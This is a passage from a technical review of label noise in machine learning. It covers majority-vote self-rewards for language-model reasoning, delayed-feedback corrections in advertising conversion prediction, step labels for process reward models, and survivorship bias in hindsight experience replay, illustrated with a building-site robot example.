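Suppose 40% of the labels are wrong, each error moves the model as far as a true label does, and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors have no shared direction, the misdirection is 26% as large as the true-label update in a batch of 256 questions and 3% as large in a batch of 25,600. If the errors are as aligned as the true labels, the misdirection is 45% as large in the smaller batch and 40% in the larger, and no batch size brings it below 40%.

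Wilson and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B-Base most closely. In that model, ρ_g was 0.022 on questions where the majority was right and about 0.007 where it was wrong. The majority-vote errors had an alignment below 0.0005 in both groups, about the same as for random rewards. At the start of training, the majority answer was right on only about a third of the questions, so most labels were wrong, but the errors had almost no common direction.

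### Five models and two ways of flipping rewards

Wilson and colleagues then compared the two updates in five models before training. They measured the cosine between the updates, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Even two true-label updates differ when they come from different questions, so they split the questions into halves and used the agreement between the true-label updates from each half as the standard. The values in the last column of the table are corrected for the limited number of questions, and sampling error can push them slightly above 1.

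| Model | True labels against true labels | Majority vote against true labels | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

Majority-vote updates agreed with true-label updates about as well as true-label updates agreed with each other. The estimates are less precise for the Llama models, with a 95% interval of 0.92 to 1.07 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for example.

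A second experiment tested the number of errors separately from their direction. The researchers started with rewards based on true answers and flipped some of them, so that the affected right answers received 0 and the affected wrong ones received 1. They flipped the same share of rewards in two versions, either at random or by a single rule that picked the longest right responses and the shortest wrong ones. The table shows the corrected cosine with the true-label update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

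| Share of rewards flipped | Random flips | Shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

When 30% of rewards are flipped at random, a right answer receives an average reward of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.3. The gap falls from 1 to 0.4, so the expected update shrinks to 40% of its size but keeps its direction. The shared rule instead rewards short responses on every question. At the same 30% rate, its push toward short responses outweighs the push toward correct ones, and the update points slightly away from the one that correct rewards would produce.

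The same distinction applies to labels drawn from outcomes. On the building site, a worn bearing that jams the wheel at random moments produces false hazard labels, which mostly weaken what the robot learns. But if stones usually lodge in the wheel long before they jam it, a rule that always labels the ground just before the jam as hazardous makes the same kind of mistake every time, and more driving will not average it away.

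### True labels still end ahead

Two training runs can produce different models even if their updates agree at each step. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with true labels and once with majority-vote rewards, using the same questions in the same order. After 20 steps, they tested both models on MATH-500, almost none of whose problems were in the training data. The accuracy of single answers rose 24 percentage points above the original model's with majority-vote rewards and 26 points with true labels. The accuracy of a vote among 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards, but to 84.5% with true labels.

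Majority-vote training therefore mainly made the model give its most common answer more consistently, and did less to make that answer correct. Among the hardest held-out problems, 66 started with a wrong majority answer, and 13 of these had a right one after 20 steps. Chance differences between samples would account for only about a third of that rate. Of the 68 that started with a right majority answer, three had a wrong one by then.

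A larger batch did not close the gap with true labels. The errors also tended slightly to repeat from one step to the next, so they accumulated slightly faster than they would have in unrelated directions. Across nine steps, the average cosine between errors at different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.400 for true-label updates. The runs lasted only 26 steps and used one model, from a family that sometimes improves even when rewards are unrelated to correctness.

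Labels from the original model also became less useful as the model changed. After 20 steps, the original model's majority answers were right on 33% of the questions and the current model's on 35%. But labels from the original model produced only 63% of the true-label update, compared with 98% for labels from the current model.

### Which models and subjects collapse

Longer training on a wider range of subjects gives less encouraging results. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen and Llama models with majority-vote rewards and tested them on other questions. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had already trained on a large amount of mathematical text, improved in both math and science. The other models failed, including Qwen2.5-3B, which improved in science at first but collapsed after about 500 steps as it converged on a single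 output. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in earlier work, where a model improves and then collapses as it learns to exploit its own pseudo-labels.

Rahman and colleagues also tested how many wrong labels each model could tolerate by replacing some of the true answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, the kind of error that a vote tends to produce. Qwen models kept improving in math and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models in those subjects, and Qwen on puzzles about graphs, did worse once half the labels were wrong. The share of wrong labels alone therefore does not determine the result, as Wilson and colleagues argue. Tolerance depends heavily on what the model already knows about the subject.

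The first update is a poor guide to the rest of a run, as results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct show. In tests by Wilson and colleagues, the model's majority-vote and true-label updates pointed in nearly the same direction. Yet when Rahman and colleagues trained it with majority-vote rewards, its accuracy on new questions stayed flat or fell. Earlier results that Wilson and colleagues collected are more favorable. In one, majority-vote rewards raised the model's score on two math benchmarks from 56.2% to 59.1%, while true labels raised it to 60.4%.

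Rahman and colleagues prepared a Llama model for this kind of training by first training the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematical text, then on worked solutions to 43,500 problems. The model then improved under majority-vote rewards. When they removed the reasoning from the worked solutions and kept only the final solutions, majority-vote training no longer helped. They link the difference to whether a model's reasoning supports its answers. In the unprepared Llama model, many right answers came after reasoning that did not justify them.

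### What repeated self-training does to confidence

Self-training can make a model's confidence less reliable even when its accuracy barely changes. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) put Qwen3-1.7B through five rounds of self-training without votes or rewards. In each round the model answered 3,000 trivia questions and then trained on all its answers. Its accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions went from 57.3% to 56.7%. The researchers had adjusted its confidence to match its accuracy at the start, but after five rounds confidence exceeded accuracy by about five percentage points. Among the fifth of answers with the highest confidence, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

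Self-training need not have this effect if the training answers are random samples from the model. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3. It samples A seven times in ten, and each time training raises A's logit by 0.3. It samples B three times in ten, and each time training lowers A's logit by 0.7. On average the two effects cancel. (A classifier that always trains on its top class has no such balance.)

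Sumit and colleagues trace the rise in confidence to two departures from this ideal. The model trained on each answer twice, and the sampling method left out the least likely words. When they removed both, the variety in the model's answers stayed constant over the five rounds, though they tried this only once.

Majority-vote rewards also upset the balance. If A is the majority answer, sampling A makes A more likely, and so does sampling B, because B earns a below-average reward. In the closest test, Sumit and colleagues kept only the half of the answers in which the model was most confident. By the end, confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.6 points. When they kept a random half instead, confidence stayed within half a point of accuracy. This result also comes from a single run, and the answers were selected by confidence rather than by vote.

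### How far the two accounts agree

The two accounts are largely compatible because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues calculate how often the label for a question is wrong, while Wilson and colleagues measure the direction of an update from many such labels. Most of the labels can therefore be wrong while the update still points in nearly the right direction. Both accept that voting will choose a wrong answer if that is the model's most likely answer.

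The AIME 2025 run that collapsed had few of the conditions that let errors cancel. Wilson and colleagues estimate that batches need about 37 to 66 questions, depending on the model, before the direction shared by true labels begins to outweigh the differences between questions. The AIME run used batches of 24. It also went through the same 30 problems 240 times, so an error on one problem could return at every pass. Wilson and colleagues predict that majority votes will fail when training revisits the same questions until their errors accumulate.

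The model's starting accuracy probably mattered as well. If none of the rollouts for a question is right, true labels give them all a reward of 0 and the question has no effect on the model, but a majority vote still rewards the most common wrong answer. Wilson and colleagues left such questions out of their main comparison because they have no true-label update to compare with. When the questions were included for Qwen3-4B-Base, misdirection in the batch rose from 43% to 75% of the size of the true-label update, although the estimated long-run direction hardly changed. With only 0.8% of its answers right, the model that collapsed on AIME 2025 probably had no right rollout for most of its questions. Repetition alone did not cause the collapse, since Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct went through the same problems 240 times and improved from 8.0% to 15.2%.

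It is still unclear whether growing error coherence causes collapse over a long run. Wilson and colleagues followed the errors for nine steps, whereas Rahman and colleagues' science run collapsed after about 500, and neither Wilson and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues measured coherence in a run that collapsed. Agreement among the rollouts is a poor warning sign. When Wilson and colleagues trained with true labels, the average share of rollouts giving the most common answer also rose, from 38% to 55%, while the share of questions with a correct majority answer stayed at roughly a third. An engineer needs at least a few answers checked from outside the model to tell a healthy run from a failing one.

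## What goes wrong when outcomes arrive late or attach to the wrong moment?

Outcomes from outside the model can correct its guesses, but they can also produce false labels. A purchase or breakdown that has not happened yet looks the same in the records as one that never will. When an outcome arrives, it does not show which earlier moment caused it.

### Purchases that have not happened yet

Much of the research on late outcomes comes from online advertising, where someone may click on an ad and buy the product hours or weeks later. The advertising system predicts the probability of a purchase after each click, which helps it decide how much to bid for ad space. Because products and campaigns change constantly, the system keeps retraining on recent clicks. If it labels every click that hasn't yet led to a purchase as negative, some of those labels will be false negatives because the purchase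 comes later.

The delays can be long. Many studies use records from the advertising company Criteo, which followed each click for 30 days. *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation for Delayed Feedback Modeling via Label Correction* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) reports that 42% of purchases in these records came within half an hour of the click, 61% within a day and 81% within a week.

Yasui, Morishita and colleagues (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, express the effect as a product:

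observed positive rate = true positive rate × probability that the outcome has arrived.

Suppose a system learns to predict which clicks lead to a purchase, and it counts a click as a failure if no purchase has arrived by the time it trains. Two groups of shoppers each buy after 10% of their clicks. The first group decides quickly, so 90% of its purchases have arrived by then. The second group takes longer, and only 40% of its purchases have arrived. The training data therefore show purchase rates of 9% and 4%, and the model learns that the first group is more than twice as likely to buy, although the groups differ only in how quickly they buy.

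Collecting more clicks does not help, because it only narrows the uncertainty around the 9% and 4% estimates. The label errors do not cancel out, because each one turns a positive into a negative, and most of them fall on the slower group.

Late outcomes can also exaggerate a real difference. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that users of the shopping app Taobao who buy more often after a click also tend to buy sooner. If the true rates in the example were 12% for the quick group and 6% for the slow one, the observed rates would be 10.8% and 2.4%, so a twofold difference would look more than fourfold.

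The building-site robot can make the same mistake. Suppose gravel jams a wheel at once, while wet clay gets into the bearing and jams the wheel three days later. If the robot retrains every night, it labels the clay safe and learns to prefer it to gravel, even if the two do equal damage.

Retraining a model on labels assigned before outcomes arrive can be worse than not retraining it. Chen, Jin and colleagues started with a model trained on older Criteo clicks and updated it hourly, waiting at most an hour before labeling each new click. The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks positives above negatives, fell from 0.831 to 0.810. When they counted only purchases within one day as positive, which leaves far fewer labels to change later, the same kind of updating raised the AUC from 0.829 to 0.838.

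### Waiting longer

The simplest remedy is to leave each click out of the training data until its outcome has had time to arrive. This assumes the wait is long enough and the world changes little in the meantime. In the Criteo data, a system has to wait two weeks to catch about 90% of purchases, and by then some campaigns have ended and others have begun. Yasui and colleagues cite an estimate that new campaigns account for 11.3% of the traffic.

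The wait must apply to positives and negatives alike. Keeping recent clicks that have already led to a purchase while dropping the unresolved ones leaves too many positives in the training data. *MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on another Criteo dataset, where 4.9% of ad displays led to a purchase. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, overestimated the rate by 3.8 percentage points on average. The models could still rank cases well. When the researchers adjusted only the overall level of a neural network's predictions, it scored almost as well as their best method.

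*Follow the Prophet* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2021) tested several waiting periods against more elaborate corrections on three advertising datasets, updating the models every hour. None of the earlier corrections did better than the best single waiting period, but the paper's own method did, by combining several periods. On the Criteo data, it trains five predictors, which wait 1, 7, 14, 21 and 30 days, and another network that learns how much weight to give each predictor from old clicks whose outcomes were already settled. No single wait was best for every click. The 30-day predictor came closest to an ideal model for 25% of clicks, the 14-day predictor for 24% and the one-day predictor for 9%.

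### Modeling the delay

The absence of a purchase three weeks after a click is much stronger evidence of a negative than its absence after an hour. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, accounted for this by training two models together. One predicts p, the probability that a click ever leads to a purchase. The other predicts how long the purchase takes, using a rate λ, where 1/λ is the average delay.

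If no purchase has followed after e days, the click may never lead to one, or the purchase may still be on its way. The probability of seeing no purchase by then is

1 − p + p × exp(−λe).

The term 1 − p covers clicks that never lead to a purchase, and the last term covers purchases still to come. Dividing the last term by the whole expression gives the probability that a click without a purchase will still lead to one. With p at 10% and an average delay of five days, that probability is 8.3% after one day and 0.2% after 20 days. Training therefore treats the day-old click as almost undecided and the 20-day-old click as almost certainly negative.

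Yasui and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training on seven sets of Criteo data. Log loss, the average cross-entropy of the predictions, fell from 0.4076 to 0.3989. The improvement required heavy computation, with 140 hours of training in total.

The model makes the strong assumption that delays are exponential, which means that purchases arrive at a steadily declining rate. Yasui and colleagues show that actual purchases follow a daily cycle because people browse more at certain hours. The cycle also varies between campaigns. *Display advertising* (Safari, Altman and Loughin, 2017) lists further assumptions, including that the true purchase rate stays fixed over time and that no purchase is reversed.

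A system that labels a purchase positive on the day it happens creates a false positive if the shopper later returns the product for a refund. Luo and colleagues therefore tried to predict purchases that would not be refunded. A model that predicted these directly overestimated their number by 24%. Predicting purchases and refunds separately, then combining the predictions, reduced the overestimate to 4%.

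### Adding a positive copy later

Some systems have to train before outcomes arrive. In *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019) found that delaying model updates at Twitter by even five minutes could seriously harm performance. They were predicting whether a user would click on a video ad, so the late outcome was the click. Their system adds each ad view to the training data immediately as a provisional negative. If a click follows, it adds a second copy labeled positive and keeps the first copy as a negative.

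Out of 100 views that lead to 10 clicks, the model therefore sees 100 negatives and 10 positives. The observed rate b is 10/110, or 9.1%. The true rate p follows from a simple correction:

p = b / (1 − b).

Here it gives 0.091/0.909, or 10%.

The correction removes the effect of counting some views twice, but not the delay. In a steady stream, clicks from older views make up for those still to come from newer ones, but a new campaign has no older views. If its first 100 views will lead to 10 clicks but only four have arrived, the formula gives 4%, the same as a simple count. The copies also change the mix of cases, because views that tend to lead to clicks are more likely to appear twice. The method assumes that this mix stays about the same, and *Real Negatives Matter* (2021) identifies that assumption as a possible source of further bias.

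In a week-long live test, the correction raised revenue per thousand ad requests by 54% over a model that treated the provisional labels as final. A version that weighted the examples differently instead of using the correction raised it by 55%. A third version, which treated the provisional negatives as unlabeled, became unstable within two days. The test did not account for advertisers' budgets, so the gains might be smaller in normal operation.

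### Changing the weights or the labels

Importance weighting makes some examples count more than others in training, so that the weighted data match the true rates. Label correction changes the labels instead. The slow group from the earlier example shows the difference. Of its 100 clicks, four have led to a purchase so far, and six more will later.

| | Observed | After weighting | After label correction |
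|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 4 | 4 × 2.5 = 10 | 4 + 96 × 0.0625 = 10 |
| Negatives | 96 | 96 × 0.9375 = 90 | 96 × 0.9375 = 90 |

Weighting multiplies each observed purchase by 2.5, because only 40% of purchases have arrived. It multiplies each observed negative by 0.9375, the share of them that are real negatives. Label correction uses an auxiliary model to estimate that each click without a purchase has a 6.25% chance of leading to one, and counts it as 6.25% positive and 93.75% negative.

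Both methods restore the 10% rate if their estimates are right. But weighting assumes that purchases that have already arrived represent similar ones that have not. If a new product has no purchases yet, weighting has nothing to multiply. Label correction can still assign some positive weight to the product's clicks if the auxiliary model classifies them as likely late purchases.

Yasui and colleagues obtained the estimates by moving the data cutoff back a week. They labeled the older clicks as the system would have labeled them then, and checked which purchases arrived during the following week. A model trained on the result learned how likely a purchase is to arrive late. The method assumes that recent delays resemble older ones and that a week is enough to reveal most late purchases, although about a fifth of Criteo purchases take longer than a week.

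The weighted model had a log loss of 0.3928 on the Criteo data, compared with 0.3989 for Chapelle's method, and trained in 2.1 hours instead of 140. On Yasui and colleagues' own advertising data, the improvement was statistically significant for a campaign that counted purchases for seven days, but not for those that counted them for three days or one. They then tested the seven-day campaign live for two weeks. The weighted model no longer underestimated purchases, so it bid more and gained 31% more purchases at 28% higher cost.

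The main test of label correction comes from Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction*. They compared label correction and importance weighting with a model trained on uncorrected labels and one trained on the final, true labels. Averaged over four network designs, label correction closed 78% of the AUC gap between those two models, while importance weighting closed about 48%.

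Label correction provably gives the right training loss on average if the auxiliary model's probabilities are right. In practice, the auxiliary model was weakest on the longest delays. Its AUC was 0.87 for the fifth of late purchases that arrived soonest and 0.78 for the fifth that arrived last.

Wang, Sun and colleagues tried two ways of letting the models correct each other, and both reduced performance. Training them together caused a sharp drop because the auxiliary model's poor early estimates introduced errors into the main model's training. Using the main model's predictions to look for late purchases in the auxiliary model's training data reduced accuracy slightly. These arrangements resemble a confirmation loop, since one model's predictions become the other's labels. Performance improved when they trained the models in turn and copied the main model's learned representation of the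 inputs, but not its predictions, into the auxiliary model.

### Which remedy works best

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, compared several of these remedies with hourly updates on the Criteo records and on 174 million clicks from an industrial advertising system. Each uncorrected label recorded whether a purchase had followed within an hour, while the true label covered 30 days. The table shows how much of the AUC gap between uncorrected and true labels each method closed.

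| Method | Criteo | Industrial data |
|---|---|---|
| Chapelle's delay model | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Importance weighting (Yasui and colleagues) | 33.9% | 25.3% |
| Combined waiting periods (Li, Pan and colleagues) | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| Label correction (Wang, Sun and colleagues) | 53.1% | 46.0% |
| TWICE | 81.8% | 72.7% |

TWICE returns to Chapelle's idea of separating how often people buy from how long they take. Labels from the first hour cannot distinguish a low purchase rate from a long delay, because both produce few early purchases. TWICE therefore learns about delays from purchases as they arrive, no matter when the click happened.

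Those arrivals can also mislead. If traffic doubled yesterday, today's purchases will include many with short delays because more of the clicks were recent. To correct for this, TWICE stores the predicted purchase probability of every past click and adds these up to estimate how many purchases each earlier period could have produced. The method assumes that the predictions are right on average and that delays stay stable within groups of similar ads.

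In an eight-day live test on the short-video platform Kwai, TWICE raised purchases and other desired actions by 2.1% and revenue by 1.9%. The model it replaced, which already used a form of importance weighting, predicted 3.9% fewer of these actions than occurred, compared with 1.0% fewer with TWICE.

The ranking of methods is less certain than it looks in the table. The total gap in AUC on the Criteo data was small, from 0.8353 with uncorrected labels to 0.8426 with true ones. The comparison also left out a simple waiting period of more than a day, which Li, Pan and colleagues had found very effective.

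Tejera Vicente and colleagues, using a different Criteo dataset and less frequent updates, found that their new method performed almost the same as the importance weighting of 2020. Their method divides the waiting period into four intervals and trains a separate output for each, using clicks or ad displays old enough to have a definite result. It reduced log loss by 36.7% compared with always predicting the average rate, while importance weighting reduced it by 36.4%.

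### One outcome for many steps

An outcome that arrives on time can still be attached to the wrong moment. The building-site robot labels the ground just before a jam as the cause. Labeling a longer stretch catches more true causes but lowers precision. The same difficulty arises when language models solve math problems, where it is easier to check because a person can read each step and judge whether it is correct.

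Developers want labels for individual steps to train process reward models, which score each step of a solution as well as its final answer. Such a model can choose the best of several solutions or supply rewards during training. Human labels are expensive, but if every step instead inherits the result of the whole solution, a mistake in step nine causes the eight correct steps before it to be labeled wrong, and faulty steps are labeled correct when the solution reaches the right answer by luck.

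Math-Shepherd, a system from 2024, derives the labels from fresh attempts instead. *SCAN* (2025) describes the general procedure:

1. Cut a written solution off after a given step.
2. Have a language model, called the completer, finish it several times from that point.
3. Label the step correct if at least one attempt reaches the known right answer, and incorrect if none does.

*Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025) lists repeated attempts among the most common ways to label steps automatically. One attraction is that a weaker model can produce labels for training a stronger one. Another is that a program can restart a written solution from any step, whereas a robot cannot easily return its wheel to its condition before a jam.

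The resulting label measures whether the completer can still reach the answer, not whether the step is correct. Suppose a step is correct, but the rest of the problem is so hard that the completer succeeds in only 10% of its attempts. With eight attempts, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that all of them fail and the correct step gets a negative label. Now suppose a step is wrong, but the completer corrects the mistake and reaches the answer in 10% of its attempts. There is a 57% chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds and the wrong step gets a positive label.

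| Attempts per step | Correct step labeled incorrect | Wrong step labeled correct |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43% | 57% |
| 32 | 3% | 97% |

More attempts therefore reduce one error and increase the other. *SCAN* attributes the noise in these labels mainly to the limits of the completer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) also finds that the labels depend heavily on which model makes the attempts, and describes how they overrate mistaken steps that the model later corrects. A completer that is better at correcting mistakes would make this overrating worse.

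### Outcome labels against human and model judgments

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the team behind the Qwen language models compared three sources of step labels: repeated attempts, as in Math-Shepherd; a language model that judged each step; and PRM800K, a collection of human labels. The team trained process reward models on each kind of label and tested them on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none.

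Human labels gave the best result on ProcessBench with the least data, 264,000 examples. Labels from the judge model came second, with 860,000 examples and an average score of 46.5 out of 100. Outcome-derived labels came last despite having the most data. When both automatic methods labeled the same solutions, the judge model's labels worked better on the harder problems, although outcome-derived labels did well on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems.

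Even the model trained on the judge's labels found the first error in only 22% to 44% of flawed solutions. It recognized 95% to 99% of error-free solutions, depending on the problem set.

A second test partly reversed the ranking. Each process reward model chose the best of eight solutions and was scored only on whether that solution had the right final answer. The average score was 64.9% with human labels and 65.3% with the judge's labels. Outcome-derived labels, the worst at locating errors, also did better than human labels on this test, probably because both the labels and the test reward steps from which a model tends to reach the right answer, whether or not the steps are sound. A developer who ran only the second test could miss this fault in the labels.

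*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* proposes to correct the labels in two ways. It adjusts for wrong steps that were later self-corrected, and it refines the labels repeatedly so that they no longer depend on a single fixed completer.

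## What does hindsight relabeling do to an agent's estimate of success?

Hindsight relabeling changes the goal of a past attempt to fit what the attempt achieved, so a failure at one task becomes a success at another. The relabeled record is true, since the agent's actions did lead to that result. But because the method picks the goal after the result is known, it can make an unreliable action look dependable.

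### Hindsight experience replay

Hindsight relabeling addresses sparse rewards, where an agent gets a useful signal only when it completes its task. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a row of bits. The agent flips one bit per step and receives a reward of −1 at every step until the row matches a target. Forty bits allow about a trillion rows, so an agent that starts by flipping bits at random will practically never find the target, and it learns nothing because every reward it receives is the same.

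Their remedy, usually abbreviated HER, has five steps:

1. Choose a goal and let the agent act for one episode. The agent's network receives the goal as an input, along with the current state.
2. Store each step of the episode with the original goal and the reward it earned.
3. Choose some extra goals from the states that the agent actually reached.
4. Store each step again under each extra goal, with the reward it would have earned if the agent had been pursuing that goal.
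5. Train the agent on random samples from the stored steps, then start a new episode.

A standard algorithm solved the bit problem for up to 13 bits without HER and up to 50 with it. Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The training algorithm failed at all three tasks on its own and solved them almost perfectly with HER. The best results came from choosing four or eight extra goals for each step, all from later in the same episode. With more than eight, performance fell because the original records made up too small a share of the data.

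HER needs an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions that the current policy would not have chosen. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that such an algorithm can replay a past episode with any goal, because the goal affects which actions the agent picks but not how the environment responds to them. This holds when the same action in the same state always has the same result. If a robot turned left at the crane and arrived at the tool shed, it will arrive there again the next time it turns left at the crane, whatever it was looking for the first time.

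### When the same action can fail

The argument fails in a stochastic environment because the extra goal depends on how chance events turned out. A relabeled copy never records a failed attempt. *GCHR* (2025), which builds on HER, describes the relabeled steps as having positive rewards by construction.

Suppose the building-site robot has to reach the tool shed, and its only decision is which route to take. A muddy shortcut gets it there 20% of the time. Otherwise the robot slides off and ends up somewhere else. Each attempt is a one-step episode, which the robot stores five times, once with the original goal and four times with the place it reached as the goal.

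When the robot arrives at the shed, all five records count the shortcut as a success for the goal "shed". When it slides into a ditch, the original record counts one failure for the shed, and the four copies count as successes for the ditch. Under the goal "shed", then, every success appears five times and every failure once. For an action that reaches its goal with probability p, the share of successes among the stored cases is

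5p / (5p + 1 − p) = 5p / (1 + 4p).

| True chance of success | Share of successes in the stored cases |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 80% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% |

The formula leaves 0% and 100% unchanged, so the method is safe when actions have fixed results. Everywhere in between it inflates the estimate, and more attempts only bring the robot closer to the wrong number. (In longer episodes the four extra goals usually differ from one another, so the exact figures change.)

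### How a bad route can overtake a good one

If the robot uses each route only when heading for the shed, a better route still looks better, because the inflated success rate rises with the true one. The ranking can reverse when the robot also uses a route for other purposes.

Suppose an icy slope carries the robot at random to one of 20 places, including the shed, so the robot's true chance of reaching the shed is 5%. The robot has tried the slope 20 times when heading for the shed and 900 times when heading elsewhere. On average, one of the 20 attempts succeeds, which gives five stored successes and 19 failures. Of the 900 attempts, 45 end at the shed by accident, and each adds four relabeled successes, or 180 in all. The remaining 855 add no failures under the goal "shed", because the robot was not trying to get there.

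| | Icy slope | Gravel road |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of reaching the shed | 5% | 50% |
| Attempts when heading for the shed | 20 | 20 |
| Attempts when heading elsewhere | 900 | 0 |
| Stored successes for the shed | 185 | 50 |
| Stored failures for the shed | 19 | 10 |
| Apparent success rate | 91% | 83% |

The robot would choose the slope, which misses the shed 19 times out of 20. Practice might not correct this error. If the robot used the slope equally often for all 20 places, the slope's apparent success rate for each place would settle at 81%.

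A robot in one simulation made much the same mistake. It could travel to a target or use a "freeze" action, which moved it to a random location and held it there for the rest of the episode. Relabeling recorded each freeze as a successful way to reach wherever the robot landed, so under HER the robot learned to freeze every time.

### Restoring the missing failures

That experiment comes from Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, who describe the problem as survivorship bias. If an accident can keep a robot from its goal, relabeling selects that goal only in the episodes where the accident did not happen. They express the distortion as a ratio, an application of Bayes' rule:

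share of an outcome in the records for a goal = true probability of the outcome × (chance that a record carries this goal after the outcome) / (chance that it carries this goal overall).

For the muddy shortcut, records of successes always carry the goal "shed", and one in five records of failures does. With successes at 20%, the overall chance that a record carries this goal is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. Among the records that carry it, successes are therefore 1/0.36, or about 2.8, times as common as in reality, and failures are 0.2/0.36, or about 0.56, times as common.

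USHER cancels the distortion with importance weighting, which advertising systems also use to correct for late purchases. It gives each success a weight of 0.36 and each failure a weight of 1.8. Five attempts on the shortcut produce, on average, five success records and four failure records for the shed. The weights add up to 1.8 for the successes and 7.2 for the failures, so the estimated success rate is 1.8/9, or 20%, which is the correct rate.

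The correction is harder to apply in real tasks. An accident may make a goal impossible to reach. Hindsight then never pairs that goal with the accident, so there is no record to reweight. USHER therefore mixes in goals drawn at random from the whole range. The probabilities in the ratio are also unknown, so a neural network has to learn them during training. Extreme weights make training unstable, and Schramm and colleagues got the best performance by keeping the weights between about 0.77 and 1.3. In the shortcut example, those limits would lower the estimate only from 56% to 43%, so the version that performs best may leave much of the bias in place.

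USHER also stores two goals with each record, the one the agent was pursuing and the one that determines the reward. Schramm and colleagues prove that this separation alone removes the bias at the agent's own goal if goals are points in a continuous space, because the chance of landing on exactly that point is zero. But a neural network gives nearby goals similar values, so inflated values for neighboring points can still affect its estimate.

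They compared HER and USHER on tasks where chance affected the result:

| Task | HER | USHER |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a risky square that stops the robot 75% of the time | Takes the short, risky path | Takes the long, safe path |
| "Freeze" action | Always freezes | Learns to reach the target |
| Car at a traffic light | Runs the red light | Waits |
| Simulated robot throwing a ball, with a 50% chance of wind | 55% success | 75% success |
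| Simulated wheeled robot on a route that is sometimes blocked | About 50% success | Nearly 100% success |
| Physical version of the wheeled robot | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

USHER matched HER on robot-arm tasks with fixed results, where the correction isn't needed, so the correction did no visible harm there. USHER requires about 2.5 times as many neural-network evaluations per update as HER. The simulations support the explanation well, since agents trained with HER took the risky option just where the theory predicts. The physical test adds little, because a difference of two successes in ten attempts could easily be chance.

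The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the robot can observe everything that affects the next state. The throwing task broke this assumption because the robot could not observe the wind, which stayed the same throughout each episode. The robot still threw more accurately with USHER than with HER, but USHER underestimated its reward.

### A different account of the bias

In *ARCHER*, Lanka and Wu (2018) had earlier attributed the bias to the agent's choice of actions. A relabeled record pairs the new goal with an action the agent took while pursuing the old one. They argue that this overstates how likely the agent would be to take that action if it were pursuing the new goal. To correct this, they give relabeled successes larger rewards than real ones, which pushes the policy toward the recorded actions and shrinks the mismatch.

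In two simulated tasks, reaching for a target and flicking a spinner, the agent learned faster than with ordinary HER when hindsight rewards were larger, and more slowly when they were smaller. The pattern held when Lanka and Wu switched from penalizing failure to rewarding success, which counts against the idea that the new rewards just sped up every update. In some tests, ordinary HER caught up later.

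Faster learning is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that their explanation is correct. Off-policy algorithms can learn the value of an action that the policy would not choose, so it is unclear why the mismatch alone should distort that value. The remedy can also make survivorship bias worse. Suppose the building-site robot receives a reward of 1 for a real success and 2 for a relabeled one. Almost all of the icy slope's successes are relabeled, so its average reward rises from 0.91 to 1.81, while the gravel road's rises only from 0.83 to 1.50. The slope's lead therefore grows. The two simulated tasks could not reveal this problem because chance had little effect on the results of an action.

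### Luck that looks like skill

A related error arises when an agent learns from past episodes that went well. A return-conditioned policy, such as Decision Transformer, trains on stored episodes to predict which action the agent took, given the state and the total reward that followed, called the return. When an engineer then asks for a high return, the policy picks actions that tended to come before one.

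Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how this fails with a simple gambling task. One action always pays 1. A second pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average, and a third is also a losing gamble. The stored data contain each action equally often. Among the episodes that returned exactly 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used the second action and got lucky. A policy asked for a return of 1 copies this mixture. It gambles a third of the time and averages

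2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17,

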